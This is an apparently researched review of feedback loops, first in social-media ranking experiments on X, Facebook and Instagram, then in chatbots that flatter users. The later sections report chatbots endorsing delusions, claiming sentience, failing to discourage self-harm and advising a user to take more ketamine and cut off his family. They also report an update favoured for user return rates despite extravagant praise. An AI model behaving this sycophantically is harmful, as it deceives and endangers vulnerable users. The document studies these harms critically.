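The polarised result depends heavily on that run's assumption that recommending an item raised a user's interest in it and not recommending it lowered that interest. Users therefore could not tire of an item they saw constantly or become curious about one they never saw. Field experiments would need to test whether real users respond this way.

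### Turning a ranked feed off

A field experiment can test a recommender's effect by removing it. On social networks, a natural replacement is the chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. In a study published in 2023, Guess and other academics worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The change reduced people's use of the platforms and substantially altered the political content they saw, but it had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or on affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one.

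Research on other platforms had similar results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles. One of them, by Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), used automated accounts to separate the effect of YouTube's recommender from that of the viewer's own choices. An older study of Facebook found that users' choices limited the range of views they encountered more than the algorithm did.

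The Facebook and Instagram result has since been disputed because Meta had emergency measures in place during the experiment. If those measures made the ranked feed milder than usual, comparing it with a chronological feed would understate the effect of the ordinary algorithm. This problem also affects independent studies, because a company can change its ranking at any time without telling outside researchers.

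The null result also leaves open whether the algorithm had changed users' opinions before the trial began. Nearly everyone in such a trial has used a ranked feed for years. If an early change in their opinions lasted, removing the ranked feed for three months would not reveal it. Testing this requires people who have not been using the algorithm.

### Turning it on and off on X

In 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, which reorders posts and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, without help from X. About 76 percent of participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it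 for about seven weeks that summer, and surveyed them before and after. Of the 4,965 people who completed both surveys, 85 percent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

This produced two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, some switched to the algorithmic feed and the rest kept the chronological one. Among the 3,759 who had started on the algorithmic feed, some switched to the chronological one.

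Switching on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's score and the average). It also moved an index of all the questions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. These shifts are small, though seven weeks is a short time. Partisanship and affective polarisation did not change. The shift in opinion seemed to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed.

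Switching the feed algorithm off had almost no effect on users' political opinions. If it had undone the effect of switching the algorithm on, the index of opinions would have moved by about −0.12. It moved by 0.02, and the reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, so a full reversal would have been easy to detect. The two effects depart from symmetry by roughly three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost, in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), that the team had expected some effect on attitudes but not such a one-sided one.

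The raw averages, in percent, show the pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise issues important to Republicans | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Consider investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

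#### What the follow lists explain

To find out why the effects were unequal, the researchers compared the contents of the two feeds. Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. A post in the algorithmic feed was about 20 percent more likely to be conservative and 3 percent more likely to be liberal than a post in the chronological feed. Posts by political activists were 27 percent more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts by news organisations were 58 percent less common.

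Among the 2,387 participants whose follow lists the team could collect, those who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but did not follow more liberal accounts. Those who switched it off kept much the same list.

A person who tried the algorithm and then turned it off would still see its influence, through accounts they had chosen to follow while using it. Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that participants saw, or would have seen, at the end of the experiment. These feeds contained 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. No such difference existed before the experiment.

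Other evidence suggests that follow lists have lasting effects. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) found that the first accounts a neutral bot followed on Twitter strongly affected what it later saw and posted. Bots that began with right-leaning sources stayed on the right, but those that began with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, so the starting point didn't always reinforce itself. Two experiments in which people left Facebook also fit the explanation, since leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. Leaving reduced political polarisation in the first experiment, in 2018. In the second, during the 2020 election, it lowered reported net votes for Trump, although that effect fell short of the significance threshold set in advance.

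If the follow lists explain the unequal effects, this is hysteresis. The paper presents this explanation cautiously, although the University of St.Gallen's summary, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, treats it as settled. The caution is justified because different people switched the algorithm on and off, and they had chosen their original feeds. Users of the chronological feed were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react to one differently in ways no survey recorded. The team also did not test whether the people who followed new accounts were the ones whose opinions changed.

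A direct test would be to switch the algorithm on for a group of people who use the chronological feed, then switch it off for a random half of them after seven weeks. Some of that half could also unfollow the accounts they had added. If opinions returned to their old level only among those who unfollowed the new accounts, the follow lists would be responsible for the lasting change.

Slow fading could also be mistaken for hysteresis. An effect of 0.12 that halves every year would shrink by only about 9 percent in seven weeks, or about 0.01, which is well inside the margin of error. The experiment can therefore rule out a quick return to earlier opinions but not a return over several years.

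#### A closed loop of unknown strength

Follow lists also close a feedback loop. X's ranking algorithm draws partly on posts from accounts the user follows, so each new follow changes what it can select next. The experiment established that the algorithm changes whom people follow, which in turn changes their chronological feed. No one has measured whether the algorithm then amplifies the new accounts and leads users to follow more like them, so the loop's gain can't be calculated.

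The table of raw averages offers weak evidence that the loop levels off within weeks. After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers much like those of people who had been using it all along. On issues important to Republicans the averages were 42.5 and 43.3 percent, and on Zelensky 40.9 and 41.0. If the loop kept pushing opinions further for years, one would expect the long-standing users to be much more conservative. The evidence is weak because those users might have held less conservative views to begin with, in which case the algorithm could have moved them much further than the averages suggest.

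### Reactions that don't reflect what users value

The models described so far assume that people react to things they like. But much engagement on social media consists of people arguing with things they dislike, so a recommender that counts every reaction as interest will serve more of what annoys its users. This loop can operate even if nobody's opinions change.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) audited Twitter's engagement-based ranking by asking users how individual tweets made them feel. Users felt better about their own political side and worse about the other after reading tweets from the ranked timeline than after reading tweets from the chronological one. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether these reactions to single tweets add up to a lasting change, and they point to the null result on Facebook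 and Instagram.

Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this affected how people felt about the opposing party. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that the method overcame an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable, because it changes a live feed without the platform's permission. In the X experiment, switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed had no such effect. One possible reason is that Piccardi's team moved only the hostile posts, while X's algorithm changes the whole mix of posts and adds a good deal of entertainment.

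A more recent study by Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, examined which values the feed ranking favours. The study shares a researcher with that team. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X and asked them about their values, such as tradition, caring and independence. A language model then rated the values expressed in posts from their feeds. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with three other rankings, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

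Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm amplified when selecting from those posts correlated negatively with the user's own (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). A second study by the same team again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (0.04).

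One possible reason is that Twitter's ranking gives heavy weight to replies, which were almost uncorrelated with people's stated values. The correlation was −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans, compared with 0.22 to 0.41 for likes and reposts. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of reactions, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, its ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other reaction counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two-thirds of the total weight.

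Epstein and colleagues propose a "flywheel" in which a user replies to a post they object to, the algorithm learns to show more such posts, and the user objects to those as well. They describe runaway loops of growing misalignment, but say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Their evidence on reactions is thin. It covers 961 reactions by 149 people on a single day, and only 6.8 percent of those, or about 65, were replies. One day of data also can't show whether misalignment grows. To detect a flywheel, someone would have to prevent a random group of users from replying, or remove replies from the ranking formula, and see whether misalignment shrinks over the following weeks.

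However, the earlier *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that for 51 far-left users, the ranking amplified posts from far-left friends by 22 percent (confidence interval 5 to 43 percent). It did not push those users towards their opponents. The two findings may be compatible, since a political ally can write posts expressing values the reader ranks low. They were also made at different times, and the platform's algorithm can change at any moment.

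### Slow loops and short experiments

The evidence is strongest for the links from the system to the user. Ranking changes what people see, and on X it increased users' activity, altered whom they followed and shifted some of their opinions. The return link exists by design, because engagement-based ranking learns from users' reactions. But nobody outside the companies has measured how strongly a change in a typical user alters what that user sees next, so field experiments have not established whether the gain of any of these loops is above or below 1.

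In the trials on X, Facebook and Instagram, the loop did not visibly run away within seven weeks or three months, but a slower one could escape notice. If a ranked feed moved an attitude by 0.005 standard deviations a week, the change after seven weeks would be 0.035, far below the smallest effect that the switch-on experiment could reliably detect. After four years at the same rate, it would reach a full standard deviation, a very large change in public opinion. Party loyalty and hostility between parties may change this slowly. The University of St.Gallen suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer to move than an experiment of several weeks allows.

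The same arithmetic is not evidence that such a drift exists. A seven-week trial would produce the same results whether a drift of 0.005 a week continued or stopped after two months. To tell these apart, researchers would have to randomly assign people to spend two months, six months or two years with the algorithm. Even that would miss a slow process that Milli and colleagues describe, in which people who write posts may learn what ranks highly and change what they write, because those posts also reach users of the chronological feed.

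## A chatbot and a single user over many conversations

A recommender system selects existing items, but a chatbot writes new text for one person. In early 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and break off contact with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts his case as an example of delusional spiralling, in which long exchanges with a chatbot leave someone dangerously sure of an outlandish belief. By the time the paper was written, the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases.

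A user's beliefs and a sycophantic chatbot's replies may directly reinforce each other. A similar loop may form around attachment, if talking to a chatbot makes people want to talk to it more.

### A model of delusional spiralling

Chandra and colleagues asked whether a spiral requires bad reasoning by the user. They simulated a user who follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts out undecided, at 50 percent. In the simulated world, vaccines are safe. A conversation lasts 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

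1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 percent of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, such as headlines from the day's news. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents a fact if neither real one will do. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
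4. The user revises her belief, and the next round begins.

The number π measures how sycophantic the chatbot is. The researchers varied it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false claim that vaccines are dangerous. The simulated chatbot only supports whatever the user said last and has no goal of persuading anyone of the claim.

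A user who takes the chatbot to be impartial treats every fact as an honest sample. An alarming fact has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each alarming fact multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by 1.5, and each reassuring fact divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, a surplus of 11 alarming facts makes her 98.9 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous and a surplus of 12 makes her 99.2 percent sure, so she crosses the line at 12. A truly impartial chatbot would report about 60 reassuring and 40 alarming facts in 100 rounds. The probability of its reaching a surplus of 12 alarming facts would be (2/3)¹², or about 0.8 percent, even if the conversation never ended.

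Sycophancy raised the rate of catastrophic spirals at every level the team tested, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, half of the users spiralled. The replies then contained no information about vaccines, so a user's early opinions, which were equally likely to lean either way, determined which way her beliefs went. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50 to 70 percent across leading models as a rough guide to real systems.

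False information alone causes some of this harm, even without a loop. To separate out the loop's effect, the team simulated a chatbot that invented facts at random, so the user's beliefs could not influence its replies. Some users still spiralled, but significantly fewer than with the sycophantic chatbot at every value of π above zero.

### Truthful chatbots and wary users

As a possible remedy, Chandra and colleagues tested a version of the chatbot that could report only true facts but still chose whichever was more flattering. Spirals became less common, but their frequency still increased with π.

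In this model, a chatbot can mislead a user with true facts. Suppose every reply is sycophantic. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot reports an alarming fact unless both available facts are reassuring, which gives a probability of 1 − (3/5)², or 0.64. If she says that they are safe, it reports an alarming fact only when both are alarming, with probability (2/5)², or 0.16. For a user whose confidence in the false claim is p, the overall probability of an alarming fact is 0.16 + 0.48p. This exceeds one half once p is above about 71 percent, and the next reply is then more likely to strengthen the false belief than to weaken it. An undecided user passes that threshold after receiving three more alarming facts than reassuring ones.

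The same calculation gives the tipping point for other levels of sycophancy:

| Sycophantic replies | Tipping point if the chatbot may invent facts | Tipping point if it reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

When 10 percent of the chatbot's replies are sycophantic, the evidence favours the truth on average, whatever the user believes. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot, because even mild sycophancy makes the evidence favour the truth less strongly, so an unlucky run of replies is more likely to bring the user to 99 percent confidence in a falsehood.

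The other remedy is to warn users. A simulated user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic estimated π from its replies while also working out whether vaccines were safe. Warned users spiralled much less often. With the chatbot that could invent facts, their rate of spiralling was still significantly above the impartial baseline for values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but it fell when π was 0.6 or higher because such heavy flattery is easy to detect. The truthful chatbot's flattery was harder to detect. With that chatbot, the rate was above the baseline for values of π from 0.2 upwards, and warned users were misled more than they were by the inventing chatbot. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental discovery in mathematics, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but they continued to spiral.

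Chandra and colleagues overstate their case when they describe their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, and she can't end the conversation. The unwarned version also starts from a false assumption about the chatbot, which correct calculation can't fix. A person who discounts most of what a chatbot writes could do better than this ideal reasoner, while someone who badly wants a claim to be true could do much worse. The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require bad reasoning, but it can't show how many real users spiral or why Torres did.

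### Whether a false belief settles

In this model, the belief of a user who trusts a fully sycophantic chatbot never settles. It is convenient to measure the belief as the logarithm of the odds, because each fact moves it by the same amount. Near even odds, the user's average lean on this scale grows by about 20 percent a round, so the loop gain is about 1.2. The growth later becomes linear instead of exponential, because one fact can add only a limited amount, but it does not stop. Measured as a probability, however, her confidence levels off just below 100 percent.

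People also forget, have doubts and talk to others. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, add a tendency to drift back towards a person's usual view. In the simplest case, where a person left alone would favour neither view, the belief changes at the rate

dH/dt = aH − 2r·sinh(H)

H is the logarithm of the odds in favour of the delusional view, and r sets how strongly the user returns to neutral. The function sinh(H) is close to H when H is small and grows exponentially when H is large. The feedback strength a is the degree to which the chatbot echoes the user multiplied by the degree to which the user enjoys flattery. For a small lean, the right-hand side is approximately (a − 2r)H, so the lean fades if a is below 2r and grows if a is above it.

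The growth then levels off. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1. At twice that value, the equation has a resting point at H ≈ 2.18, or about 90 percent confidence. The user moves away from neutral and settles there or at the mirror-image point on the side of reality.

Outside evidence can dislodge the belief only if it is strong enough. If evidence exerts a constant pull towards reality, the pull must exceed about 0.33 on the model's scale when a is 1.5 and about 0.90 when a is 2, so a third more feedback nearly triples the evidence needed. A weaker pull only lowers the user's confidence somewhat while it lasts. Once the belief has been dislodged, it does not return by itself even if the evidence stops (hysteresis).

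Ghosh and colleagues did not fit their model to data, so no one knows whether typical users are above or below the threshold. In the model, a chatbot that is harmless to most people could still push someone with an unusually strong liking for flattery past the threshold.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested a similar mechanism on people in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They used the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, in which the player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. In their version, all three numbers had to be even. The 557 participants guessed the rule, rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The game lasted three rounds.

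The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions. Every set of numbers it showed was supposed to obey the true rule, so it did not need to give anyone false information. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", for example, 8-10-12 would fit the guess and 2-8-14 would contradict it.

| How the chatbot chose the next numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
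|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With the fixed list there is no loop, because the participant's guess does not affect the next numbers. Removing the loop raised the discovery rate to five times that of the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot produced about the same results as the one instructed to confirm guesses. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including the one between 8.4 and 14.1 percent. About 16 percent of participants with the random list gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2 percent of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but the gap in confidence is too large for missing ratings to explain.

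A fifth version of the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking but none about which numbers to choose. With this version, 11.8 percent of participants found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than the warmth of the tone, although the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

Batista and Griffiths also derive that when a large group of ideal reasoners receive only examples that fit their guesses, each one should grow more certain of some hypothesis, but the group's average belief should stay the same. A survey that measured only the average would not detect the effect.

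The experiment consisted of three rounds of a number puzzle, which took the median participant 5.4 minutes, and nobody had a personal stake in the answer. It can't show whether confidence would keep rising over weeks, or whether people would be as easily led on questions about their own lives.

### People who learn a machine's bias

Earlier experiments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) followed a bias from people to a machine and back to people. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants called 53 percent of all the sets "more sad".

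The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers. When they tested it on new sets, half of which were again sadder, it labelled 65 percent "more sad", a bias of 15 percentage points compared with 3 in the answers it was trained on.

The amplification came from inconsistency in the human answers. If the training labels accurately reflect the faces, a network can predict them by learning to recognise sadness, and a general preference for "more sad" adds little accuracy. But people were right only 63 percent of the time. When the faces predict the labels poorly, a network can gain accuracy by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot confirmed this by training the network on two other sets of labels, each with the same bias of 3 points. The network's bias stayed at 3 points when the labels were otherwise accurate. When they were otherwise random, the network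 answered "more sad" every time, a bias of 50 points, because that guess matched the labels more often than any other strategy.

New participants then judged sets of faces, saw the network's answer after each judgment, and could change their own. Before seeing any of the network's answers, they had called 49.9 percent of the sets "more sad". During the 300 trials with the network, they called 56.3 percent of the sets "more sad" in their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer for that set. This share rose from 50.7 percent in the first block to 61.4 percent in the last. By the last block, they had moved about three-quarters of the way to the network's level of bias.

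The amplification did not occur when the researchers replaced the network with a second group of people. After studying the first group's answers, the second group called 54.8 percent of new sets "more sad", not significantly different from the first group's 53 percent. The people who then saw the second group's answers did not become more biased. Participants also learned less of the network's bias when the researchers presented the network as another person, so part of its influence came from the label "AI".

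The paper describes a snowball effect, but the experiment went round the loop only once, and nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. Multiplying the two measured effects suggests that a bias of 3 points returned as one of about 11, nearly four times as large. The bias can't keep growing at that rate for long, because its maximum is 50 points and the network's amplification depends on how noisy the new answers are. People in the experiment also lost their initial bias with practice when left alone. Finding out where the loop settles would require repeatedly retraining the network and bringing in new participants. A conversation with a chatbot also differs from this experiment because it involves no retraining.

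### Chat logs from people who came to harm

Researchers can't ethically try to make someone delusional, so laboratory tasks avoid the beliefs that matter most here. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) instead studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The team defined 28 kinds of message, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and used another language model to label every message. The model's labels matched the majority of human raters 78 percent of the time on a sample of 560, so the totals are approximate.

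The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 percent of their messages and attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5 percent. About half of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light. All 19 users at some point treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed to be sentient. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages, though romance may result from deep involvement as well as cause it.

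*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared two statistical models of these conversations to test whether the user and the chatbot influenced each other. The first included the effect of each one's messages on the other's later messages. The second left out the chatbot's effect on the user, and it fitted the logs significantly worse. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6 percent of their messages, compared with 15.3 percent for users.

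This is the closest anyone has come to observing the whole loop in real conversations, but a better fit shows only that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user will write later. Something the model omits could produce the same pattern, such as a sleepless week in which the user writes more and stranger messages and the chatbot responds in kind. The sample is also a serious problem. The participants volunteered because they had been harmed, many through a support group and some after referral by journalists. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusion, so the study has no comparison group of people who had equally long and flattering conversations but stayed well. Without one, it can't show how common spirals are or which chatbot habits make them more likely.

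Researchers can also use the logs to test newer chatbots. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gave a range of models 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users and scored the replies those models would have sent at each turn. In the relevant stretches of the original logs, 86.2 percent of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, showed such behaviour in 15.6 percent of its replies.

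This comparison exaggerates the progress. The researchers had selected stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and when they ran GPT-4o on them again, its rate was only 50.3 percent. Roughly half of the apparent improvement therefore occurred without a new model. Newer models were not always better, since the older GPT-4 Turbo had a rate of 32.3 percent.

Longer histories made the replies worse. With 350 earlier messages added, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. In GPT-5.4, each 100 additional messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after the team controlled for the amount of delusional behaviour in the earlier replies. This is good evidence that a conversation's history affects the chatbot's next reply. But no user saw the new replies,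 so the test doesn't measure the other half of the loop, which is how replies affect the user. A model that scores well on a conversation that had already gone wrong with GPT-4o might have prevented the problem if it had been used from the start, or might have misled the user in some other way.

### Loneliness and time spent

People who use a chatbot for company might enter a different loop. If the chatbot reduces the time they spend with others, they may become lonelier and turn to it more. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that looked for such effects in 981 people. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The team randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics,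 impersonal topics or anything they chose.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, even after researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot having caused either change. The correlation therefore can't establish influence in either direction. To find out, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

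The random assignments gave mixed results. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those with text. Those who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who could choose their topics. Adjusting for use makes these comparisons harder to interpret, because the expressive voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using a chatbot made people lonelier.

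Average use stayed at about five minutes a day throughout the month. A strong loop between loneliness and use should have increased use for at least some people, though the average could hide an increase among a minority. The daily five-minute requirement probably also kept everyone's use near that level.

### Wanting more while liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied how strongly a chatbot behaved like a friend, using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it writes. Adding the vector made the chatbot warmer and more inclined to claim feelings and experiences, and subtracting it made the chatbot cold and formal. The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every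 weekday for four weeks.

At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Each week, participants were sadder that their conversations were over, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

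The researchers borrow a distinction from research on addiction between liking something and wanting it. They measured liking by how likeable and engaging people found the chatbot, and wanting by the sadness when the week's conversations ended. They then sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month:

| | Wanted it more | Wanted it less |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
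| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues regard the 23.0 percent who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency. But that figure covers everyone in the trial, including people with the cold, formal versions. The relationship-seeking versions produced one additional case for every 23 people, compared with the relationship-avoiding ones. Together with the reported odds ratio, this implies rates of about 25 and 21 percent, so most of the people in this group would probably have shown the same pattern with a less friendly chatbot. The difference was larger, at one additional case per 11 people, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot were compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. The 23.0 percent also includes anyone whose liking fell while their wanting rose, however small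 the changes.

After the month of conversations, people with relationship-seeking versions also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek companionship from AI in future, and their belief that AI systems are conscious rose by 4.9 points relative to the other group. In a separate trial where people had only one session, neither effect was detectable a month later. The relationship-seeking versions produced no measurable improvement in emotional or social health over the month.

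Kirk and colleagues suggest that such systems may create self-reinforcing demand. Their trial measured how the chatbot's behaviour affected how much people wanted it, but the schedule fixed how often they talked to it, so people who came to want it more could not use it more. Fang and colleagues let people extend their conversations but did not randomise the amount of use. Neither trial can therefore show whether wanting and use increase each other.

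Attachment and appeal were highest with a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot and declined at the strongest setting, where people seemed to find its displays of emotion off-putting. A developer who kept making a chatbot more relationship-seeking would therefore eventually make it less appealing. Most chatbots may still be below that point, since the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28 on the researchers' scale and the peak was at about 0.5.

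The spread of responses matters as much as the averages. Nearly a fifth of participants came to both like and want the chatbot less, so for them repeated use worked against further attachment. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who were prone to emotional attachment tended to become lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent. A single loop gain for all users could hide these differences. If the gain is 0.5 for 90% of users and 1.1 for the other 10%, the average is 0.56. With that gain the effects would die out, but for the 10% they would keep growing.

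Delusional spirals may be much rarer than that. A harm that affected one user in a thousand would produce about one case in the trial of 981 people and two in the trial of 2,028, too few for either team to distinguish from chance.

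## Training models on users' approval and return visits

The loops between a chatbot and a single user leave the model unchanged, but users' approval can shape the next version. Approval can enter training automatically as part of the reward signal, or people at the company can compare several finished versions and release the one that users liked best or returned to most often.

### Reward weights and release decisions

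Developers usually combine several reward signals, each with its own weight, and changing the weights can change which answers training favours even when users' opinions stay the same. Suppose a blunt answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval. If quality counts for 75 percent and approval for 25 percent, the blunt answer gets 0.70 and the flattering one 0.675, so training favours bluntness. If quality counts for 65 percent and approval for 35 percent, the totals are 0.66 and 0.705, so training favours flattery.

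Choosing which finished version to release by its return rate can have a similar effect, even without training on approval. Suppose five candidate versions differ by chance in how agreeable they are, and agreeableness correlates at 0.3 with how often users return. The version with the highest return rate will then be, on average, about 0.35 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical candidate. If engineers build each new set of five candidates from the previous winner and choose the same way, the fifth release will be, on average, about 1.7 standard deviations more agreeable than a typical candidate from the first set.

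In this example, each release keeps the previous increase in agreeableness and adds an equal one, so agreeableness rises linearly. The rise would accelerate only if the selection became stronger, for instance because people who had got used to agreement came to value it more. It would stop if extra agreeableness no longer brought people back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

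*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among many candidate versions of ChatGPT that its engineers had produced. The New York Times investigation draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI picked the handful of candidates that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then ran A/B tests on them. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

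OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tested HH by hand. According to one member, the team thought it felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. The company writes that it had to weigh good test results against the subjective impressions of a few experts, that it based its decision on users' positive reactions, and that the decision was wrong.

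The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test report. The difference matters because better tests might have been enough if the concern was only vague, but they would not help much if managers had a specific warning and gave more weight to return rates.

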